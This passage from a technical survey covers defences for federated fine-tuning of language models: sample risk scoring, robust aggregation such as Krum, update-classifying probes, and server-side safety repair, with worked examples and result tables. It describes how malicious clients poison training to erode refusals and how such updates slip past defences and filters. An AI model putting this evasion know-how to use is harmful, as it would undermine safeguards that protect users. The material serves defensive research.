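where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the training loss on x and ∇S is the gradient of S. (The full formula also includes the optimiser's adjustment of the first gradient.) Training moves the weights against ∇L(x), so a positive score means that learning from x will lower S and make a refusal less likely.

For example, if a model has two weights, with ∇L(x) = (−2, 1) and ∇S = (−3, 1), the risk score is (−2) × (−3) + 1 × 1 = 7. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step changes the weights by (0.2, −0.1). This changes S by 0.2 × (−3) + (−0.1) × 1 = −0.7, a fall equal to the learning rate times the risk score.

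Removing high-scoring samples lowered the attack success rate to 1% for both the openly harmful and the identity samples. But the method assumes that the developer has a reliable safety test, and Hu, Huang and colleagues exclude hidden triggers that such a test would miss.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* computes a similar score in a different way. It trains one copy of a model on harmful data and another on safety preferences, and records the direction in which each copy's weights move. During fine-tuning on ordinary data, the model's weights drifted steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all in the safe one. Safety declined slowly at first and then collapsed. A sample's risk score measures how much more the weight update it produces points in the harmful direction than in the safe one.

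To test the scores, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately on five groups of 1,000 Dolly samples, ordered from highest to lowest risk. The attack success rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The researchers tried twelve combinations of model, dataset and harmful direction, and the rate fell from each group to the next in ten of them.

Zhang and colleagues score training samples using the model's internal activations instead of gradients. They compare the activations when the model complies with harmful requests and when it refuses them, and call the average difference a "compliance direction". A sample gets a high score if its answer lies far along this direction. In their tests, they took 10,000 samples from each dataset, removed the highest-scoring 20% and fine-tuned on the rest. This filtering reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Fine-tuning Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on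 Alpaca raised the attack success rate on direct harmful requests from 11.0% to 61.75% without filtering and to 32.5% with it. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on Dolly raised the rate from 12.75% to 79.0% without filtering and to 60.0% with it.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports smaller gains on a much larger dataset. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning collection, by how similar their gradients were to those of known unsafe answers, and removed the most similar 20%. Attacks that optimised a string of text to break the model's refusals succeeded 37% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B trained on the remaining data, compared with 47.7% after training on the full dataset. When a language model instead chose which 20% to remove by judging the content, the success rate was almost unchanged, at 47.3%.

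Some deliberately poisoned data can get past many kinds of data filter, so *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) recommends also auditing the trained model.

### Whether clients could compute risk scores

All four groups ran their experiments on data held in one place, but clients could do the calculations themselves. The harmful and safe directions in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* came from public datasets, so a server could prepare them without any private data. Reddy and colleagues summarise their unsafe answers as the centres of clusters in a compressed space. A server could send clients those centres instead of a library of harmful text.

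The extra computation looks manageable for any client that can already fine-tune the model. Hu, Huang and colleagues found that scoring a dataset takes about as long as training on it once, which adds 25% to a run that goes through the data four times. Zhang and colleagues' method needs only forward passes through the model.

The scoring model can also be smaller than the one being trained. Reddy and colleagues computed all their scores with a 0.6-billion-weight model, using gradients from only its last four blocks of layers. At the speed they report, scoring 1,000 examples takes about half a minute on one H100, another data-centre chip. The filtered data helped models from three families. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, scores from an 8-billion-weight model correctly ranked the risk for a 32-billion-weight one.

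However, Reddy and colleagues found that one model's gradients couldn't always be used to detect another model's harmful answers. This was in a separate experiment on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. *DataShield* (2026), a different method with the same name as Zhang and colleagues', combines signals from several models so that the filtered data suit many target models. Running several models would multiply the client's work, although the server could choose small ones.

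Federated training adds two problems that these papers don't address. One is where to set the cut-off for deleting samples. Suppose two clients have 1,000 samples each, and the first has no risky samples while the second has 400. If both delete the 20% with the highest risk scores, the first loses 200 good samples and the second keeps at least 200 risky ones. Using the same cut-off score for every client would avoid this, but to set it, the server would need to know roughly how the scores are distributed. Clients could count their samples in each range of scores and combine the counts through secure aggregation.

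GradShield first sets its threshold by fitting one or two bell curves to the scores. It then fine-tunes and tests the model, and adjusts the threshold if the model fails. In a federation, each adjustment could mean repeating many rounds of training. If clients set their own thresholds this way, those with the most harmful data would have the most trouble. When 90% of the samples were harmful, the first threshold still gave an attack success rate of 95%, and the second reduced it to 25%.

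The other problem is that the scores depend on the shared model's weights, which change every round. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a poor choice of starting weights made the scores much worse at finding the riskiest samples: training on the group scored as riskiest led to an attack success rate of 38.4% instead of 71.3%. Clients might therefore have to recompute their scores as training goes on. A phone that takes part only once would compute them once, but a hospital that takes part in many rounds might have to do so repeatedly.

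### Errors that the server cannot check

With a central dataset, a developer can read a few hundred of the deleted samples and check whether the filter was right to delete them. In a federation, the server sees neither the deleted samples nor the ones that remain. Noh could calculate the filter's precision, 56.7%, only because the public data came with labels. If the filter had the same precision on real phones, the developer would have no direct way to find out.

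The errors will probably also affect some clients more than others, because a sexual health clinic, a crisis line or a police force will have many legitimate texts that resemble harmful ones. *DataShield* leaves medical, legal and financial data to future work. Risk scores can also flag texts that seem even less suspicious. The examples that Reddy and colleagues' filter removed most often included arithmetic word problems and requests for simple Python functions. They stress that they haven't shown that the features of these examples cause the damage, so a client could lose useful data for no good reason.

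Under FedAvg, a client with many false positives loses influence as well as data. Suppose a clinic and an office each have 1,000 samples, and the filter removes 600 from the clinic and 100 from the office. If the server weights each client by the data it has left, the clinic's share of the average falls from 50% to 400/1,300, or 31%. Using the original counts would preserve the clinic's share, but its update would still come from the 400 texts least typical of its work.

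Clients could report how many samples they deleted, and secure aggregation could limit the server's view to the total. This reveals the filter's flag rate but not its error rate. If the filter catches a share r of harmful samples and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable ones, and a share p of all the data is harmful, then the flag rate is

q = r · p + f · (1 − p)

The server can solve this for the harmful share, p = (q − f) / (r − f). With the values from Noh's experiment, r = 0.737 and f = 169/700 ≈ 0.241, a flag rate of 39% gives p ≈ 30%, which is correct. If the filter catches only half of the harmful samples on the clients' real data, the flag rate falls to about 32%. The server, still assuming r = 0.737, then calculates a harmful share of 16%, so the data looks safer only because the filter misses more of the harmful samples.

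Only someone who can read the data can check r and f. A hospital could ask a staff member to review a random selection of flagged and unflagged samples and report the two error rates to the server. This would take a few hours and disclose no text. Phone users could occasionally be asked whether a flagged message was harmful, but many would ignore the question, and those with something to hide would have a reason to lie.

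## Detecting harmful clients from the updates they send

A malicious client can skip the safety filter, but it still has to send an update to influence the shared model. Many defences therefore have the server examine the update instead of the client's data. Most require the server to see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation alone doesn't allow.

Older defences compare the updates with one another and discard or limit those that stand out. Some newer ones train a classifier to recognise harmful updates. The main experiments on language models have given conflicting results on whether harmful updates look different from honest ones.

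### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule whose result a few extreme updates cannot move very far. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each model weight separately. ("Byzantine" describes participants that may send anything.) The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the clients' updates. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

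Krum compares whole updates instead. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, had software bugs and biased local data in mind as well as attackers. Suppose n clients send updates and the server expects at most f of them to be malicious. Krum gives the update uᵢ the score

score(i) = Σⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

where the sum covers the n − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ. The server then uses the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others. A variant called Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring updates and averages them.

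In a simple example, seven clients train a model with a single weight, and two of them are malicious. The honest updates are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, with a mean of 5.2. If the malicious clients send 30 and 35, the mean of all seven updates is 13. The median is 6, and the trimmed mean, after dropping the two highest and two lowest values, is (5 + 6 + 9) / 3 ≈ 6.7. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. Here it selects 4, whose nearest neighbours are 5, 6 and 2, giving a score of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The score of 30 is 1,042.

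| Rule | Malicious clients send 30 and 35 | Malicious clients both send 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13 | 6 |
| Median | 6 | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Krum | 4 | 8 |

In the last column, the malicious updates fall inside the honest range. The median is no better than the mean, and the trimmed mean is slightly worse. Krum selects a malicious update because the two 8s are each other's nearest neighbours.

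All three rules assume that harmful updates lie far from honest ones. Yin and colleagues warned in 2018 that malicious values of moderate size are hard to detect and can still do significant damage.

The mathematical guarantees for these rules also weaken as honest clients become more different from one another. For a slightly adapted Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared distance between the chosen update and the honest mean is at most

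6 · (1 + f / (n − 2f))

times the honest updates' average squared distance from that mean. In the example, the factor is 10 and the average squared distance is 5.36, so the result can be up to √53.6 ≈ 7.3 away from 5.2. Anything between about −2 and 12.5 would satisfy the guarantee, and that is a wider range than the honest updates cover.

The original proof for Krum requires even closer agreement. If up to three of ten clients are malicious, the formula in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) requires the average honest gradient to be more than nine times as long as one client's typical deviation from it. Clients can reduce that deviation by computing gradients on larger batches, but *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) notes that it shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

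Adding more clients doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each of K clients holds N examples and a share α of the clients is malicious. For a standard class of simple learning problems, Yin and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee an error below roughly

α / √N + 1 / √(N·K)

Adding clients shrinks only the second term. The first term, which represents the malicious clients' effect, shrinks only if each client has more data. This analysis assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same source, so even these reductions may not hold for a federation that combines a hospital with a law firm.

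### Clients that train on harmful answers

Ye and colleagues tested six robust rules on language models. Ten clients, three of them malicious, held 500 examples each. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random, and each trained a LoRA adapter on Llama2-7B for ten steps.

The honest clients had conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two collections of real exchanges with chatbots. The malicious clients had harmful requests with compliant answers, either from the public dataset BeaverTails or from MaliciousGen, which the researchers generated with a language model. Besides the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, the researchers tried DnC, FoolsGold and Residual. DnC removes a preset number of updates that stand out along the main direction of variation, while FoolsGold and Residual change each client's weight.

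The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that the final model handled safely according to MD-Judge.

| Rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no malicious clients | 66.15 | 43.27 | 66.15 | 43.27 |
| FedAvg | 25.96 | 12.31 | 11.35 | 5.78 |
| Median | 23.85 | 10.58 | 13.65 | 10.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 14.04 | 9.62 | 5.96 |
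| Krum | 27.88 | 9.42 | 16.73 | 7.89 |
| DnC | 25.38 | 7.12 | 12.12 | 9.04 |
| FoolsGold | 25.00 | 10.96 | 12.12 | 6.35 |
| Residual | 23.65 | 10.77 | 10.19 | 6.15 |

In the first setting, the malicious clients cut the safety rate from 66.15% to 25.96%. The best robust rule, Krum, raised it to 27.88%, a gain of ten safe answers on 520 requests, which could easily be chance. The model's helpfulness score on MT-Bench only fell from 4.19 to 4.14, so tracking helpfulness alone would not have revealed the attack.

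Ye and colleagues say existing defences improve safety by at most four percentage points, but their own results include larger gains. Krum added 5.4 points with LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen, and DnC raised safety from 30.58% to 45.58%, as measured by the phrase rule, with WildChat and MaliciousGen. But no defence restored safety to near the level of a federation without malicious clients.

With WildChat and BeaverTails, one malicious client in ten lowered the rule-based safety rate from 79.04% to 54.81%. Krum and DnC made it worse, at about 48%. With two malicious clients, the same two rules helped considerably. DnC reached 56.73%, compared with 36.15% for FedAvg. With four, the benefit disappeared. This irregular pattern suggests that the rules' success depended largely on which clients the server happened to pick.

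The sampling put the robust rules at a serious disadvantage. Krum's guarantee requires n ≥ 2f + 3, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of malicious ones, so with three updates it covers no malicious clients. The median of three values fails whenever two are malicious. If the server picks three clients at random from seven honest and three malicious ones, malicious clients are the majority with probability 22/120, or in about 18 of the 100 rounds.

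Still, sampling doesn't explain everything, because malicious clients were in the minority in the other 82 or so rounds, and the median ended up no safer than FedAvg in two of the four settings. The attack also worked in larger federations with the same 30% share of malicious clients. With 50 clients, the safety rate fell from 55.96% to 11.35%, and it was 10.77% with Krum. With 100 clients, it fell from 54.62% to 9.42%, and it was 14.04% with Krum. Results were similar with a different model, Mistral-7B.

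The experiments started from the pre-trained version of Llama2-7B, which had no safety tuning. The 66.15% therefore reflects what the model learned from honest clients' conversations, and the malicious clients mainly stopped it from learning to refuse. Most real federations would start from an aligned chat model, so a malicious client would have to undo existing refusals, which might leave a clearer trace in its update. But honest fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so honest clients might leave a similar trace. These experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

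### Why the updates might look alike

Ye and colleagues explain the failure of the robust rules with an argument that has four premises:

1. Honest clients mostly train the model to answer ordinary requests directly and in detail.
2. Malicious clients train it to answer harmful requests directly and in detail.
3. Similar training goals produce similar updates.
4. Robust rules can exclude only updates that differ noticeably from the rest.

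If all four hold, robust rules cannot exclude the malicious clients. Ye and colleagues contrast this with older attacks on image classifiers, in which a malicious client labels pictures of dogs as cats. Honest clients label such pictures as dogs, so the malicious client's update conflicts with theirs and stands out.

To check the conclusion, they set up a more varied federation of ten clients, with two clients for each of five datasets, three of them honest and two harmful. After 100 rounds, they compared every pair of updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The malicious clients did not form a visible cluster. Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero and kept some malicious ones. (With four malicious clients, Krum's guarantee would need at least eleven updates.)

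The first two premises are reasonable for these datasets, although an honest client whose data contain many refusals would teach the opposite of what a malicious client teaches. The third premise is the weakest, because similar goals can still differ, and an adapter has millions of numbers in which a difference could appear. The fourth describes rules that measure the overall distance between updates, and a method designed to look for a known difference could do better.

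### A probe for harmful updates

*Safe-FedLLM* describes a method in which the server simulates a federation of honest and malicious clients before the real one starts, and collects labelled examples of their updates. The server then trains a probe, a simple classifier, to tell honest updates from malicious ones.

The probe looks only at the B matrices of the adapter in the model's first layer. Let ΔB be the change in these matrices since local training began. The server writes all the numbers in ΔB as one long list x and divides it by its length, x̃ = x / ‖x‖, so that only the direction of the change matters. The estimated probability that the update is malicious is

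s = σ(a · x̃ + c)

where σ is the same function as in the DPO formula, and the list of coefficients a and the constant c come from training the probe. Each coefficient states how strongly a change in one number points to a malicious client.

In federated averaging, the server multiplies each client's usual weight by a safety factor based on these probabilities. If the average factor in a round is below 0.2, the server skips the round, since most of the clients are probably malicious. The researchers tried three ways to calculate the factor:

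- **Step-level.** The probe judges the adapter after each of the client's ten local steps and counts a step as malicious if s is at least 0.8. The factor is the share of steps that it judged honest, with older rounds counting for less.
- **Client-level.** The probe judges only the final update. The factor falls as s rises, and the server averages it over all the rounds in which the client took part.
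- **Shadow-level.** The client trains a second adapter, which the server uses only for detection and never adds to the shared model. If the probe flags a share ρ of this adapter's steps, the factor is (1 − ρ)⁷. One flagged step in ten reduces the client's weight to 48%, and five reduce it to less than 1%.

The experiments followed Ye and colleagues' design, with the same four datasets and ten clients, three of which were sampled in each of 100 rounds. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives MD-Judge safety rates when 30% of clients were malicious and used BeaverTails, except in the first row, where no clients were malicious.

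| Method | Llama, LMSYS-Chat | Llama, WildChat | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no malicious clients | 75.77 | 53.85 | 96.15 | 95.00 |
| FedAvg | 14.81 | 7.88 | 44.23 | 37.69 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.58 | 4.42 | 59.04 | 60.96 |
| FoolsGold | 18.08 | 7.69 | 60.96 | 57.88 |
| Probe, step-level | 76.35 | 52.50 | 58.46 | 72.12 |
| Probe, client-level | 65.96 | 54.81 | 56.73 | 75.77 |
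| Probe, shadow-level | 77.12 | 51.35 | 96.92 | 95.96 |

On Llama with LMSYS-Chat, the shadow-level probe raised safety from 14.81% to 77.12%, about as high as with no malicious clients. It did equally well on Qwen. The other two variants were less reliable on Qwen, where both scored below Multi-Krum and FoolsGold when tested with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails.

Ye and colleagues' conclusion about robust rules also doesn't hold for every model. Multi-Krum raised safety by about 15 to 30 points in all four Qwen settings, though safety remained far below its level without an attack.

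Unlike the median or Krum, the probe doesn't need most clients to be honest. When half the clients were malicious, the shadow-level variant reached 75.38% on Llama with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, compared with 7.69% for FedAvg. With WildChat, it reached only 41.54%.

Helpfulness stayed about the same in most tests. The exception was the step-level variant on Llama with WildChat and BeaverTails, where the MT-Bench score was 3.02, compared with 3.95 for FedAvg.

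### How both findings can be true

Ye and colleagues found no clusters in the updates, while *Safe-FedLLM* reports that a simple classifier can separate harmful updates from benign ones. These findings are compatible, because a small but consistent difference can have little effect on the overall distance between two updates.

Suppose an update has 1,001 numbers. The first 1,000 vary randomly between clients with a variance of 1, because each client has different data. The last number is −2 for honest clients and +2 for malicious ones. The average squared distance is about 2,000 between two honest updates, since each random number contributes 2, and about 2,016 between an honest and a malicious update. These distances have a standard deviation of about 89, so the extra 16 is too small to spot by comparing pairs. A probe that puts all its weight on the last number would classify every client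 correctly.

Real updates are messier than this, but the principle is the same. Cosine similarity and Krum treat all directions alike, while a probe learns from labelled examples which direction separates malicious updates from honest ones. The charts in *Safe-FedLLM* show honest and malicious updates in separate groups, but they don't contradict Ye and colleagues either. *Safe-FedLLM* uses linear discriminant analysis to draw them, which relies on the labels to choose the view that best separates the groups. A server without labels would have no basis for choosing that view.

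The measurements also come from different points in training. Ye and colleagues compared updates after 100 rounds, whereas the probe was trained on the first ten rounds of its simulated federation and became less precise as training went on. The updates may actually become harder to tell apart in later rounds.

Ye and colleagues' third premise therefore needs a qualification. Similar goals produce updates that are similar enough overall to defeat the rules they tested, but a classifier trained on labelled examples can still use the remaining difference to tell them apart. The server would have to get the right examples, which is a separate problem.

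### What the probe depends on

**Starting weights.** The probe works only if the clients' adapters start from the same random numbers as the adapters it was trained on. In LoRA, the gradient for B is G·Aᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, so the change in B depends on A. If G = (3, 1) and A = (1, 0), the gradient for B is 3. If A = (−1, 0), it is −3, and the same data push B in the opposite direction. *Safe-FedLLM* warns that a common start may be hard to guarantee in a real federation. This seems manageable if the server sends out the adapter, because the server can then choose the starting numbers and train the probe with them.

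A probe trained for one model may work poorly on another, or even on a different version of the same model. The server therefore has to repeat the simulation whenever it changes the base model. This is inconvenient but feasible, since the simulation needs only ten rounds.

**Drift.** The updates that clients send change as the shared model changes, and the probe's precision declines. The step-level and client-level variants therefore stop updating a client's factor after round 20. From then on, the server would not detect an honest client acquiring harmful data. The shadow-level variant avoids the problem because its second adapter is separate from the shared model. However, the second adapter doubles the number of trainable weights, and GPU memory use rose from 20.62 GB to 41.24 GB in the tests, which few phones could support.

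The labelled updates used to train the probe came from the same datasets as the clients' data in the test. The researchers removed overlapping examples, but the style and topics stayed the same. In each test, all honest clients drew on one dataset and all malicious clients on another. The probe might therefore have learned to distinguish BeaverTails from LMSYS-Chat rather than harmful training from harmless training.

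A stronger test would use malicious data from a source the probe had never seen, and honest clients with unusual data, such as a poison control centre or a company that fine-tunes on code. It should also include clients with a few harmful examples among many good ones. Every malicious client in these experiments trained only on harmful data, so we can learn little from the results about unaware clients, who are likely to have mixed data. The probe could also misclassify an honest client that trains on harmful requests paired with refusals, as in FedDetox.

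The shadow-level and step-level variants both rely on information from the client being checked. The shadow-level variant had the best results overall, but the client trains and maintains the second adapter itself, and a malicious client has no reason to train it on the same data as the adapter that contributes to the shared model. In the step-level variant, the server would have to trust the client's account of its earlier steps, because an ordinary client sends only its final update.

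The client-level variant is the only one that evaluates exactly what the server adds to the model, so its results are the most relevant for malicious clients. Measured by MD-Judge, it beat every older rule in seven of the eight combinations of model and data, often by a wide margin. It never excludes a client completely. An update that the probe rates as certainly malicious keeps about 13% of its normal weight. If the other two clients in the round look honest, that update's share of the average falls from a third to about 6%.

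**Access to single updates.** The probe needs each client's first-layer matrices, so it cannot run on a sum.

False alarms also matter more in a real federation than in these tests. On Llama with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the client-level probe caught every malicious update and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the honest ones. These rates match a count of 60 updates, the number produced in the first 20 rounds, with all 20 malicious updates and three of the 40 honest ones flagged. In a federation of 1,000 clients with only ten malicious, a probe with the same error rates would flag all ten along with about 74 honest clients, so about seven in eight flagged clients would be honest. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more malicious updates through.

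### Screening without labelled updates

A server that cannot obtain suitable examples might look for a part of the update where harmful training is easier to see. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a language model and contain only a small fraction of its weights. This method needs no labelled updates or trained probe.

The server stores each client's latest changes to these layers. For every weight, it calculates the median change across clients and the typical distance from that median, then measures how unusual each current client is. It fits one bell curve to the results, then two, and checks whether the second curve improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. If it does, the server keeps the group closer to the median and discards the other.

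Li and colleagues trained three types of small language model from scratch with 200 clients. When 40% of the clients were malicious, models trained with FedLNS had lower perplexity than those trained with any of six rival methods, meaning they assigned higher probability to the correct words in test text. FedLNS reduced perplexity by up to 18.57%.

But the malicious clients in these tests trained on wrong words instead of harmful answers. They are probably easier to detect because their goal contradicts the honest one, as with the mislabelled pictures in Ye and colleagues' comparison. FedLNS may not detect a client that teaches fluent, accurate answers to dangerous questions.

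FedLNS also doesn't fit the usual way of fine-tuning language models in a federation. Standard LoRA leaves the normalisation layers fixed, so the server would have no changes to examine unless clients trained those layers too. The server also needs to recognise clients from one round to the next, which is realistic for hospitals but not for phones that take part once. Li and colleagues don't consider clients that deliberately imitate honest changes. FedLNS needs no labels because it relies on the same assumption as the median and Krum, that harmful updates lie further from the centre than honest ones.

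### Testing each client's model

The server can test what an update does instead of studying its numbers. It adds one client's update to the shared model, then checks how well the resulting model performs ordinary tasks and whether it answers harmful requests. This test doesn't depend on the disputed question of whether harmful and harmless updates look alike. It could also catch a client that doesn't know its data have made the model less safe.

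The tests take time. Running all 520 AdvBench requests on three clients' models means generating 1,560 answers per round, or 156,000 over 100 rounds. A server could use a small random sample of the requests, but the result would be less certain. Even with only 20 requests per phone, a round with 1,000 phones would require 20,000 answers.

Honest clients can also fail such a test, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A server that rejected every such update might therefore exclude many clients with clean data. If it tolerated some weakening, malicious clients could weaken refusals by the same amount without being rejected.

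The 2026 study *Ghost in the Cloud* found that server-side checks of performance and outputs are unreliable against a determined participant, so a client that passes them may still be dishonest.

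## Aligning the model on the server between and after training rounds

No check reliably keeps harmful clients out, so the server may also have to correct the combined model. In server-side alignment, the server uses its own safety data to train this model to refuse harmful requests.

Aligning the model on the server works at every level of visibility, since the server needs only the combined model. It also leaves any differential privacy guarantee intact, because it makes no further use of the clients' data.

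If the server uses the combined model to write safety data, the data may contain passages from clients' records, since fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce their training text. A server without differential privacy can avoid this by using a different model to write the data.

The server can align the model before the first round, after every round, or once before release. An ordinary chat model is already aligned when the first round begins, but client training can then weaken its refusals. If the server realigns the model after every round, clients always download a corrected model, but the server has to repeat the work each time. Realigning once before release takes less work, but clients receive uncorrected models until then.

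### One repair after the last round

Ye and colleagues tested a single repair on the models that their malicious clients had damaged. After the last of 100 rounds, the server trained the combined LoRA adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some paired harmful requests with safe answers, and others paired ordinary requests with helpful answers to keep the model useful. The repair was half as long as the client training, in which the shared model had gone through 1,000 steps in sequence, ten in each round.

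The researchers compared three sources of repair data: existing datasets, a separate language model (Mistral) and the damaged model. In the last two cases, each model generated the requests and then the responses. For harmful requests, they added a reminder that the request was unsafe and asked for a safe response.

The table shows MD-Judge safety rates on AdvBench in per cent, with MT-Bench helpfulness scores in brackets. Each column heading lists the honest clients' data first and the malicious clients' second.

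| Model | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients, no repair | 66.15 (4.19) | 43.27 (4.75) | 66.15 (4.19) | 43.27 (4.75) |
| Malicious clients, no repair | 25.96 (4.14) | 12.31 (4.54) | 11.35 (4.19) | 5.78 (4.40) |
| Repair with existing data | 44.23 (4.11) | 17.50 (4.85) | 34.32 (4.19) | 13.27 (4.61) |
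| Repair with data from a separate model | 84.23 (4.23) | 82.12 (4.33) | 83.08 (4.18) | 72.50 (4.13) |
| Repair with data from the damaged model | 72.88 (3.73) | 57.69 (4.39) | 72.69 (3.89) | 62.12 (4.33) |

The model's safety after repair depended more on the repair data than on the attack. Both kinds of generated data made the model safer than it would have been without malicious clients, while existing data never brought it back to that level. The damaged model answered most harmful requests unsafely, but it could still repair itself because it could write a safe answer when reminded to. This self-repair lowered its helpfulness by up to 0.41 points.

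The test behind the MaliciousGen columns favors the method. According to the paper's appendix, the safe and harmful answers were generated for the same questions, so the server trained on the same requests that the malicious clients had used, which a real server wouldn't know. But repair with Mistral's data worked just as well against BeaverTails, so the overlap probably isn't the main reason for the method's success.

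Ye and colleagues also repaired models that the server had combined with each of the six robust aggregation rules. Safety rates after repair ranged from 82.31% to 88.08%, compared with 84.23% for plain averaging. A federation that can't easily run those rules because it uses secure aggregation would therefore have lost at most 3.85 percentage points in this test. The repair also worked in larger federations, with safety rates of 80.77% for 50 clients and 82.12% for 100.

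Repair with Mistral's data also helped in the WildChat federation without malicious clients, raising the safety rate from 43.27% to 74.62%. That is lower than the 82.12% reached after an attack with BeaverTails. The attack is unlikely to have improved the repair, so differences of several points between runs may be due to chance.

Fewer repair steps may be enough. The researchers tried between 100 and 500 steps with data from the damaged model. In the WildChat and BeaverTails setting, the lowest safety rate across these runs was 41.73%, compared with 12.31% before repair. Helpfulness was highest at 400 steps.

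This Llama 2 model had never had safety training, so the repair was its first thorough training in refusing. That is a slightly different task from restoring refusals that clients have weakened.

### Constitutional AI after every round

Noh repaired the model at the end of each round, before the server sent it back to the clients. The repair used constitutional AI, which trains the model on its own revised answers. One pass through the repair data took about 80 minutes on four A100 chips, so 50 rounds would have taken about 67 hours.

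To save time, Noh ran only 50 training iterations per round instead of a full pass. This cut the repair time by 96%, to 3.2 minutes per round. Over 50 rounds, the repairs still took 160 minutes, compared with 140 minutes for the federated training itself, so they more than doubled the total computing time.

The table shows the results with FedAvg. In the HHH test, the model picks the better of two answers to each of 438 questions, so guessing would score about 50%.

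| Model | AdvBench safety rate | HHH accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before federated training | 99.6% | 60.0% | 6.8 |
| After training, no protection | 72.5% | 49.3% | 2.7 |
| Constitutional AI every round | 96.2% | 57.3% | 5.8 |
| Client-side filter and constitutional AI | 96.3% | 63.7% | 6.1 |

Constitutional AI restored most of the model's safety and, unlike the repairs in the previous experiment, much of its helpfulness. The model had more helpfulness to recover here. The revised answers, written by a language model, were also probably closer to the model's original style than the clients' data were. With SCAFFOLD, the safety rate similarly rose from 72.7% to 96.5%, and the MT-Bench score from 2.9 to 5.9.

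Noh describes the filter and constitutional AI as complementary. On AdvBench, however, adding the filter produced only one more safe answer out of 520 with FedAvg and three more with SCAFFOLD. The clearest benefit was on HHH with FedAvg, where the model got about 28 more questions right. With SCAFFOLD, the gain was about six questions, and helpfulness fell by 0.1. The filter also threw away nearly a quarter of the acceptable training data, so it may not be worthwhile for a federation that already repairs its model every round.

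The server's repair prompts came from SQuARe, the same collection as the clients' data, which is an advantage real servers would rarely have. The experiments also don't show that frequent repair produces a better final model than one long repair. The 160 minutes would have been enough for two full passes after the last round, and a federation would need to compare frequent repair with those two passes before choosing between them.

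### A toy model of erosion and repair

A toy model can show how repair and client training interact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in the example are invented.

Measure unsafety as the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely. In each round, client training adds d points, and the server then removes a share r of the total. If uₜ is the level after the repair in round t, then

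uₜ = (1 − r) · (uₜ₋₁ + d)

The level stops rising when each repair removes as much as the clients add. That happens when r · (u + d) = d, so it settles at

u = (1 − r) · d / r

If the clients add 6 points per round and the server then removes 60% of the total, the level after repair settles at 0.4 × 6 / 0.6 = 4 points. If the server removes only 30%, it settles at 14 points.

| After round | No repair | Repair every round (r = 0.6) |
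|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 30 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 60 | 4.0 |

Repairing the model every round limits the damage but never removes all of it, because the clients add more each time. A single repair after round 10 would have to remove 93% of the damage to bring it down to the same 4 points.

Even if it did, the clients would have had worse models throughout training. Over the ten rounds, they would have downloaded models with levels of 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 54. This doesn't matter much if they only train these models. But a phone might use each new version straight away in its assistant or keyboard, and a hospital might try out an early version with its staff. Clients can also keep an unrepaired copy after the official release.

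Server-side alignment protects only the version that the server releases. Clients may keep training the model after release, for example to adapt it to their own records, and the server no longer gets it back to repair. Each further round adds 6 points, so after five rounds the level would be 4 + 5 × 6 = 34 points.

Real training is less regular than this. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, safety declined slowly at first and then collapsed, so d would depend on how far the erosion had gone. It would also depend on the last repair, because a harmful answer tends to produce a larger gradient when the model has just become less likely to give it. A malicious client's data may therefore change the model more after a more thorough repair.

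With these reservations, Noh's FedAvg results suggest that weak repairs can be enough if they are frequent. Without repair, unsafe answers on AdvBench rose from 0.4% to 27.5% in 50 rounds, or about 0.54 percentage points per round. With repair, they ended at 3.8%. If the toy model held, each repair would have removed only about an eighth of the unsafety, since (7/8 × 0.54) / (1/8) ≈ 3.8.

### Harmless data and long training

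Harmless data contribute to d too, and how much depends on the task. *Unforgotten Safety* aligned LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data. The attack success rate, averaged over three lists of harmful requests, was 66.0% after training on school mathematics, 46.4% after Python programming, and 6.2% after classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

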